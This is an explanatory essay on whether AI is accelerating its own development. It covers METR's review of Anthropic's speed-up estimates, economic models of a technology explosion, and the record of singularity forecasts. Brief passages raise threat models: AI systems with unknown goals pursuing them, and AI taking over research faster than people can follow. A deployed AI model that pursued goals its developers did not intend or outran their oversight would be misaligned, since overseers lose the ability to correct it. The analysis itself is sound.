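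Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant, and that few of its contributions are fully autonomous. METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. It also found no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. METR therefore concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its latest view.

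METR also says its estimate of the acceleration could be too high if it gave too little weight to human causes, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It says the estimate could be too low if some growth rates have continued to rise recently, or if AECI scores have understated the models' growing effect in the real world.

METR applies its estimate only to "well-specified tasks". Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, explain that a program or a language model can grade these tasks, whereas "messy" tasks are harder to define. Setting the direction of a research programme is a messy task, and the AECI might hardly show a standstill in that skill.

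### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and METR could disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic's reason for the removals, which was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

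Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report on the day it came out. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

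His argument about a roadmap is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to examine the evidence on bottlenecks, which matters most for whether the acceleration will continue. They can still dispute the AECI estimate, because METR published it. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

thezvi takes the redactions to imply that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be so. METR, though, describes much of the hidden evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, and says that its own researchers and Anthropic's are both very unsure how to put it together. METR's team also disagreed internally, and the estimate of "around twice" is the view of most of its members.

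### A threshold close to the measurement

AI companies have begun to set thresholds for automated research that call for stronger precautions once acceleration reaches a certain level. To apply these thresholds, a company must measure acceleration precisely enough to tell whether it has crossed them.

Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. A private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also acknowledged that an overall speed-up above two "seems plausible". METR calculated from one indicator in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and thought that calling this about double would have informed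 readers better.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also wrote that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, it looked as if the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

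The AECI can't settle whether the rate of progress has doubled, because its estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The answer also depends on whether we count all of the acceleration or only the part due to AI. If AI accounts for 80 percent of it, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level, compared with 1.9 in total. A company that wants to avoid triggering its own rules has some room to choose the lower number, which is a good reason to have outsiders do the measuring.

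### Why code counts and staff polls run high

The most striking figures about automated research measure the work put into it rather than the resulting progress. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared programs as in 2021 to 2024.

An eightfold increase in code does not mean an eightfold increase in research, because coding is only part of the work. But Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that it still implies a large increase in output. If a researcher spent half the day coding and half on everything else, and each project needed the two in fixed proportions, making coding instantaneous would let the researcher finish twice as many projects. The amount of code would also only double. An eightfold increase therefore means that the proportions can't have been fixed, and that researchers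 found uses for much more code. In every economic model Kwa tried, a researcher's total output had more than doubled.

Kwa's conclusion depends on a line of code being as good and as compact as it was before 2025. A reader of his note added that the reasoning also seems to require that no code is wasted. That is a lot to assume when code takes almost no effort to produce, since people may ask for a chart they glance at once, or for three versions of a program and keep only one. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion.

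Anthropic employees reported even higher gains in informal polls on Slack, the company's internal chat system. Those who used its best internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, up from about half that a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company.

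The second problem is that even accurate answers would not directly measure how much AI speeds up progress. If AI makes the coding half of a job twelve times as fast and leaves the other half alone, the whole job goes only 1.85 times as fast. If the whole research workforce became twelve times as productive, progress in the standard model with λ = 0.6 would be about 4.4 times as fast, before allowing for any shortage of chips for experiments.

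METR had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in its review of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). It objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how badly people estimate such effects. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index classifies research and development work by how much of it AI does, rather than by how productive people say they feel. The levels run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does the work by itself. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 or above rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Claude at least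 collaborates on more than 90 percent of the work, but it has not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

That is a steep rise in six months, and one would expect to see it early in an intelligence explosion. But the index tracks who does the work and is a poor guide to speed. If Claude finished its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The work that people still lead may also be the hardest. Anthropic would like other companies to publish similar figures, though it admits that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

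### How much research AI can do alone

In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its models completed real research tasks with and without human help, grouped by how long a person would need to do them. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, uses these figures in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* to argue that full automation is much further away than benchmarks suggest.

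OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention only 86 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that their 80 percent horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80 percent of the time, was roughly 15 minutes. That figure covers the first seven months of the year, and July alone was similar. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 percent horizon of about three hours, twelve times as long. Naam uses ECI scores to estimate benchmark horizons of 4 and 11 hours for OpenAI's newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which would be 16 and 44 times as long as the 15-minute figure.

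He acknowledges that the two measurements are not directly comparable. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way of scoring the answer, whereas a researcher often explains only part of what she wants at first and clarifies the rest as she works. Some interventions will have happened because the researcher changed her mind, not because the model needed help. As the models improve, staff may also give them harder tasks, which would keep the success rate flat. Even so, these differences are unlikely to account for the whole gap, which is more than tenfold.

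None of this contradicts METR's main finding. An assistant that someone has to correct every 15 minutes can still double that person's speed, and METR was told that most of the gain comes from assistance. Naam's evidence counts more against a runaway loop, because in Tadepalli's model the speed-up has a limit unless people's share of the work keeps shrinking, and OpenAI's figures show little sign that it shrank between January and July.

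The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the missing abilities to arrive suddenly. In a passage quoted in noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that by autumn 2026 one had solved a problem from the Millennium Prize list. He thinks AI research is similar to the mathematics AI is good at, with many easy gains for anyone persistent enough to collect them. The comparison seems stronger for work whose success a computer can measure in minutes, such as making a training program run faster, than for ideas that take a large training run to test.

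OpenAI's statements have become more emphatic. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, opens by claiming that the capabilities of leading models "are rapidly accelerating". Later that month, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a shared measure of progress and announced that OpenAI had published its own record on it.

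The measure is perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". It shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Perplexity has an advantage over benchmarks because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of exam questions.

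But outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from the company's internal code. Pachocki also concedes, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI associates those techniques with the speed-up of 2024, so a chart of perplexity could show steady progress through the clearest acceleration on record.

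### One step, a rising rate or a loop

METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when reasoning models arrived. If its estimate is right, a second acceleration has followed the first within about two years. This is consistent with a rising growth rate, but also with two separate gains that happened to come close together, the first from a new training method and the second from AI assistants that write code well.

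Anthropic's successive estimates seem to favour a rising rate, but they all lie within METR's interval. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. The estimate for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and METR's, about six weeks after the Opus 5.5 documentation, was 1.9. A few strong models can change the slope considerably when the whole period is only a year, and three of the models used for the higher estimate finished training within about four months of one another.

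The evidence for a self-sustaining loop is weaker still. AI companies have kept adding chips while their models improved, so nobody has observed such a loop with the other inputs held constant. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but that doesn't show what would have happened if compute had not grown.

Estimates of how much stronger the loop would have to be to sustain itself also differ widely. Naam calculates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation that less than a doubling would be enough, though the true shortfall is probably larger.

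Another year of AECI scores would help tell these possibilities apart. If Anthropic's models keep improving at about twice the old rate, the change since October 2025 was a one-time step. If the rate rises to three or four times the old one while computing power grows no faster than before, the case for a loop becomes much stronger.

AI companies have started to delay training on purpose. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic has decided to delay the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. If scores flatten in 2027, it may be difficult to tell whether the cause is a deliberate pause or AI doing little to speed up its own development.

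## Whether faster AI means faster change in the world

If Anthropic's models kept improving at three or four times their old rate, AI would be changing very fast, but a hospital or a bus company might hardly be affected at first. A technological singularity also requires someone to turn what AI discovers into things people use. A company with a new drug, for example, has to test it on patients, get it approved, build a production line, and persuade insurers to pay for it and doctors to prescribe it.

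Some of these steps take just as long when research is faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), gives an example from the Covid pandemic. The US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

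### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless think that AI will probably bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade, starting soon after it can match the world's human researchers. They don't think this requires a software-only explosion.

They compare two growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. In early 2025, by their estimate, the amount of research AI systems could do was growing about 25-fold a year, because models were becoming roughly ten times more efficient each year and companies had about 2.5 times as much computing power to run them on. Such growth makes little difference while AI does hardly any research. But if AI did 1 percent as much research as people do, 25-fold growth would bring it to a quarter as much a year later, and more than six times as much the year after that.

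They consider two cases for the decade after AI and human research effort become equal:

| Growth per year | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

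In the conservative case, a shortage of electricity stops training runs from growing, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement.

In the standard model of research, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole, the returns to research are about 0.3. This is far below the threshold of 1 above which technology in general would keep accelerating by itself. Progress speeds up in this model only because the number of AI researchers rises so quickly. A century of progress in a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort, or roughly a doubling every year. The conservative case would bring more than 300 years of progress.

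The conservative case is less cautious than it sounds, because it assumes that algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year for ten years after training runs have stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved faster for large models than for small ones, so progress might slow once training runs stop growing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also needs laboratories and that some experiments can't be hurried. But they argue that the overall pace depends on the average across fields, so progress in mathematics and computer simulation could make up for a standstill in medicine. AI could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning the most useful experiments. To allow for these obstacles, they raise the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold. The increase in the conservative case is still more than a thousand times larger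 than that.

The point about averages weakens their conclusion, though. Their list of what the last century brought includes penicillin, jet aircraft and national electricity grids. A decade that produced a century's worth of new mathematics but no new medicines would be much less of an upheaval for most people.

The result depends even more on the form of the model. In a footnote, they consider Trammell's suggestion that the pace of progress might rise only with the logarithm of research effort, because AI would soon run out of research tasks that can be done in parallel. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then make progress about 13 times as fast by the end of the decade. If effort grew steadily, the decade would produce about 70 years of progress, or less if ideas also got harder to find. They concede that on this version their case "no longer seems clear". Even so, 70 years of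 progress in ten would be far faster than anything in modern history.

### From new technology to new factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish this "technology explosion" from an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained increase in the growth rate of physical production. Once someone works out how to make a better battery, factories still have to make enough of them for every car. Machines have never multiplied explosively, because each new one needs people to build, supply and run it. If robots could do nearly all of that work, factories could produce the robots and parts for more factories, and output might double every few years or even every few months.

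They support this with a calculation about a robot that costs $100,000 and does work that pays a person $50,000 a year. The robot works almost around the clock, so it does the work of about five people, worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity and upkeep, it pays for itself in less than six months, and its owner can buy another.

The calculation assumes that the robot can do the job, which is the hard part. In 2025, they described general-purpose robots as about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. They expect AI to solve most of the problem of controlling robots, and they expect mass production to bring down the cost. Planning rules could also cause delays, though in their view any country that waived the rules would soon have most of the world's industry. That would happen only if robots were already good enough to give the country such a large advantage.

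### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed opposing view in April 2025, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will take effect as electricity and the internet did, at a speed that people and institutions largely determine. They count those technologies as normal too, although both transformed society, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

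They divide the process into four stages. Narayanan gave an example of each in slides for a World Bank conference:

- researchers develop a new method or capability, such as large language models;
- companies build products with it, such as an AI code editor;
- early users learn what it is good for, for example by making simple apps;
- society adapts to it, for instance by getting used to extremely personalised software.

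Different things limit the speed of each stage. A chatbot company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but a hospital may need years to change who signs off a diagnosis. The last stage often requires many organisations to act together or a legislature to act, and sometimes they fail to. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks.

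So their forecast of slow change doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he expects AI's main effects to take decades.

They also think the usual figures exaggerate how fast AI is spreading, because those figures count people who have access to it or have tried it. According to Narayanan's slides, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The guide cites a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, but much of that use was for tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

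One of their examples can be read the other way. Almost a year after OpenAI first released reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users turned to them on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically, though most people had not learned anything new or reorganised their work. Some of what looks like slow adoption may therefore be poor design, which developers can fix quickly. Product updates will not remove other constraints, such as a hospital's legal duties.

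Critics have focused on whether AI has to pass through these stages. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, treats recursive self-improvement as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. MacAskill and Moorhouse could accept this and still argue that AI would help people remove them, since cheap and capable AI would increase what people lose with each month of delay.

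*Lab vs. Life*, a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, makes a more specific objection. Normal technologies improve slowly because developers learn from actual use. Waymo spent about twenty years developing its self-driving cars, with painstaking trials on real roads, and when the reply appeared they still did not offer rides on motorways or in snow. AlphaZero needed about three hours of training to play chess better than any human ever has, because it learned by playing against itself. If AI research is more like chess, AI could improve very quickly without waiting for customers. The first stage would then no longer depend on the later ones, but the resulting AI would still have to go through them.

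Narayanan has since stated the exception more openly. The guide said the framework applied even to self-improving AI, although a footnote acknowledged that the framework was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. In his July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement.

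Some harms from AI can also come quickly even if organisations are slow to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for a large organisation to adopt it. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), broadly accepts their view of the economy but considers the risks of AI far from normal.

Researchers who publish on AI have also tended to expect a delay. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked how likely global technological progress was to speed up dramatically once machines reached a human-like level of ability. The median answer was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty, the same as in earlier surveys going back to 2016.

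### When slow tasks hold up fast ones

Suppose a company takes 100 days to bring out a new product, 90 for design and 10 for safety tests. If AI makes design instant, the tests still take 10 days, so the project goes at most ten times as fast, the same limit as in Thorstad's bottleneck example. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast as before.

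The limit can change, because once the tests take up all the remaining time, the company has a strong reason to shorten them. Cutting them to five days would double its speed again.

Price changes also make slow tasks more important to an economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention American farming, which employed a large share of workers in 1900 and now produces less than 1 percent of national output. Farmers became far more productive, but people don't eat ten times as much when food gets cheap. They spend the savings on other things, including services that are hard to speed up. If AI makes software and analysis almost free, their share of output may shrink too, and growth would then depend mostly on whatever is still slow.

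How much this limits growth depends on how easily machine work can replace human work. Economists measure that ease with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms increase their use of machine work relative to human work when the relative price of machine work falls by 1 percent. The table shows the factor by which output rises when machine work increases and human work stays the same, if the two contribute equally at the start.

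| Increase in machine work | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.26 | 32 | 96 |
| 1 million-fold | 1.26 | 1,000 | 42,000 |

Output has a ceiling, however many machines there are, only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and human labor (a measure of how easily one can replace the other) is below 1. That ceiling rises if AI keeps taking over tasks that only people could do before, as in the growth model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

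The economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on climate change, built a test of the singularity around this question. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) uses "singularity" to mean a boundary after which economic growth accelerates sharply. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, with an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improve by a steady 10 percent a year. Economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant, because machines gradually account for a growing share of production. This kind of economic singularity would not need an intelligence explosion.

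Nordhaus identified six signs that should appear if the economy were heading towards a singularity, and checked them against economic data. For example, productivity growth should be speeding up, and the share of income going to owners of capital should be rising towards 100 percent. A forum summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, notes that productivity growth was slowing. According to Hanson's post, four of the six signs pointed away from a singularity. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which means not before 2100 according to the forum summary. The final version of his paper came out in 2021.

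These tests used data from before ChatGPT, so they can't show what recent AI has done. In his simulation, the change also builds up slowly, and an economy in the early stages of that change could look ordinary. The more recent figures that Thompson uses, as Kapoor and Narayanan report them, don't show a break either. In spring 2026, American economic growth was about average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

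The elasticity also matters for MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast. When they account for laboratories, they assume an elasticity of exactly 1 between thinking and physical work, and give thinking a weight of 70 percent. A thousandfold increase in thinking then multiplies research effort by about 126, even with no additional laboratory equipment. With an elasticity of 0.25, research effort in the same laboratories would stay below 1.5 times today's level, however much thinking AI did. Nobody knows the right value for science as a whole, but the lower one would eliminate the forecast's large safety margin.

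### From code to finished software

The value of 0.25 comes from software, where AI tools are most advanced and each stage of the work leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. This table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

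| Measure | After adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A seventeenfold increase in code led to only 30 percent more finished releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases.

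Data from four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, show even less change among users. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

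The study can't measure software quality directly. It also leaves out programs that companies write for themselves, which could account for a large part of the benefit. The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so a motivated developer might have become more productive anyway, although the researchers matched developers carefully and found no difference in earlier trends. Still, the gap between 17.3 and 1.3 is too wide for small biases to explain.

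Slow adoption of the tools is unlikely to be the main reason. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers, which found that by the end of 2024 programmers in the United States were writing about a third of their new functions with AI. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones, so a firm could not tell who had gained just by counting the staff who used AI.

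AI can sometimes do almost all of a large job. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues examined the claim and found that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had published neither the code nor a check for whether the agents had copied existing code. Simple operating systems are a common student project, with many examples online. Kapoor and colleagues still accept that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for a very long time without getting stuck.

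A clearer case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has predicted more than 200 million structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed about 80 years to determine as many structures by experiment as AlphaFold predicted in one year. Its predictions leave out details that matter for designing drugs. Chemists still have to find molecules that bind to the proteins, and doctors have to test them in patients, so AlphaFold's largest effects on medicine are probably yet to come.

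## How far the future could still be predicted

The slower the effects of AI spread, the easier they are to see coming. If a drug takes ten years to get from a computer's prediction to a pharmacy, doctors, regulators and investors have ten years' notice. Vinge thought people would lose this foresight once there were greater-than-human minds. He expected people to talk about the singularity more and more as it approached, but wrote that it might still be "a great surprise and a greater unknown" when it happened.

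Calling the singularity unpredictable can mean that nobody knows when superhuman AI will arrive, what it will do, or what society will be like afterwards. People can know a lot about one of these and little about another. Seismologists can describe fairly well what a large earthquake would do to Tokyo, but they can't say which year it will come. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster knows when the game starts and that the grandmaster will win, but can't predict the moves.

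### Predicting a stronger player

Vinge first met the problem when he wanted to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, and the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about AI theory, includes this recollection and adds that Deep Blue's programmers had to give up predicting its moves to build a program that played chess better than they did.

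The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goals. The result is limited to predictions that are both precise and consistent. In chess, a beginner can often guess that a strong program will make an obvious recapture, and anyone with a second copy of the program can find its next move by running the copy.

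Yudkowsky used Deep Blue to explain Vinge's claim in 2007, and a year later he answered the claim with another chess example in the blog post *Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He wrote that he can't predict a superior player's moves but can predict that the player will win, and that the more a move surprises him, the surer he becomes of losing. He told a reader that he was finishing the post years after starting it and that some of the material had appeared in a draft elsewhere.

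He developed the case further in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences. Suppose Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster. An amateur guessing either player's next move can only choose the best move he can find himself, so he makes the same guess for both. Yet he believes that Kasparov is the better player, which means he expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns.

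One reader objected that a player who moves at random is just as unpredictable, and that the outcome is just as clear, except that the random player loses. Arbital's article explains the difference with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. For every position, an observer estimates the probability of each move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. If there are 20 legal moves and he has no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, he gives each 5 percent. His forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move he thought unlikely probably has an advantage he missed if Deep Blue makes it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

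So an observer can know more about the outcome a capable planner will reach than about the steps it will take. This is a good answer to the claim that people can know nothing about minds greater than their own, but it depends on two conditions that chess happens to meet.

The first is a known goal. The visitor has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight. The rules of chess define winning, but developers may not know what a trained AI system is aiming for. Without that knowledge, the argument supports only the prediction that the system will probably get whatever it wants. Arbital adds that people might still recognise some of its methods. If explorers found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

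The second condition is a large difference in strength. An amateur who watches Kasparov play an equal can predict neither the moves nor the winner. If several companies or governments had AI systems of similar ability and different aims, no one could use the chess argument to predict which would prevail.

Even when both conditions hold, the prediction gives little detail. "Kasparov wins" is consistent with an enormous number of final chess positions. Someone certain that AI would cure cancer by 2040 would still know little about how people would then earn a living, where they would live or who would govern them.

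### Claims about life after the singularity

Hardly anyone holds strictly to the view that nothing can be known about the world after the singularity. Vinge begins his own essay by predicting that the human era will end shortly after superhuman intelligence becomes possible, and Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines. Someone who did hold the view strictly would have no grounds for promising abundance or warning of extinction.

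The chess case suggests how someone could hold a definite view about the outcome without contradiction. An optimist would have to argue that the systems will share people's goals and be able to achieve them, and a pessimist that they will probably have other goals and be powerful enough to achieve those. Other people can examine these claims about goals and abilities, and the idea that the future is unknowable supports neither argument.

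Uncertainty can still be a reason for caution. A driver in thick fog has good reason to slow down, even with no particular reason to expect a wall ahead.

Uncertainty alone is also not enough for a singularity. People already live without reliable forecasts of next year's share prices or the weather six weeks from now. Vinge's claim is interesting only if it means that people would lose the ability to predict things they can predict today. An insurer can estimate how many of its forty-year-old customers will be alive in thirty years, and a city can estimate how much water it will need in ten. If routine forecasts like these began to fail in many fields at once, that would be much better evidence of a singularity than a feeling that the future has become strange.

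### The record of dated forecasts

The arrival date is the easiest of the three to check, because some of the dates have passed.

| Forecaster | Year made | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not within the twentieth century | Did not happen |
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level intelligence in supercomputers by 2010 | Did not happen |
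| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, the singularity by 2045 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | AI takes over AI research and far surpasses people during 2027 | Not yet due |

Good was wrong about the date, but he claimed only that the event was more likely than not. A forecaster who gives events a 60 percent chance should be wrong four times in ten, so one failure is weak evidence against his judgement. The evidence against Moravec's judgement is stronger. In 1998 he moved his date for human-level AI to 2040, thirty years later than the date he had given ten years earlier.

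Vinge's essay contains two forecasts that people often confuse. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that people would have "the technological means" to create it within thirty years, or by 2023. Nobody had created a superhuman mind by then, but a defender could say that the means existed in chips and training methods that people had yet to use fully. The 2030 date is a better test because it concerns the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

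Whether Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI for 2029 comes true will depend on how strictly people define "human-level". Doing everything that any human being can do, which includes matching the best surgeon, plumber and novelist, is a far higher standard than conversing in writing as well as a person. His forecast of a singularity in 2045 may never be testable, because he gives no threshold for when it begins.

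*AI 2027* is easier to prove wrong than the older forecasts because it describes a sequence of events, so readers can check the early steps without waiting for the last one. In its story, AI systems start 2027 by carrying out research tasks under human direction, then run open-ended research programmes on thousands of chips, and finally improve themselves faster than people can follow. The title overstates the writers' confidence, since several of them had median estimates later than 2027 when they published it.

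Two failed forecasts and three unresolved ones are too few to show whether forecasters in this field generally predict dates that are too early. They do show that a predicted date means little without an agreed test of whether the event has happened.

### How definitions move a forecast by decades

A survey can collect many people's estimates under one definition. In four informal polls that Bostrom and his colleague Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050. The research group AI Impacts has since run larger surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. It asks some respondents for the year by which an event has a given probability of happening, and others for the probability that it happens within a given number of years, because the two questions tend to produce different answers.

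*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that covered two similar-sounding events, among others. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines, without help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, the 50 percent date was 2116.

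Respondents' forecast for when machines could do every occupation was 69 years later than their forecast for every task. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions asked what would be feasible, so slow adoption can't explain the difference. Perhaps people think of problems on a computer when they read "every task", and of nurses and electricians when they read "every occupation". Whatever the reason, respondents can't have been reporting firm, carefully considered beliefs about one future. The forecast date for tasks was also thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey only a year before.

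Two forecasters who expect the same developments can still give different dates for AGI because they define it differently. Suppose both expect AI to be able to do any desk job by 2032, robots to be able to do any manual job by 2045, and those robots to cost less than human workers by 2060. If one defines AGI as AI that can do any desk job, and the other as machines that can do every kind of work more cheaply than people, their dates will be 28 years apart.

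Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and can update their answers at any time, has two well-known questions about when AI will meet a set of requirements. The harder one requires an AI to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, among other tasks, so the forecast depends partly on robotics. The easier one requires no robot, and forecasters have generally expected AI to meet its requirements years earlier.

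In a survey published in 2017, AI Impacts also asked about the intelligence explosion. It described an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years, and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
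| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

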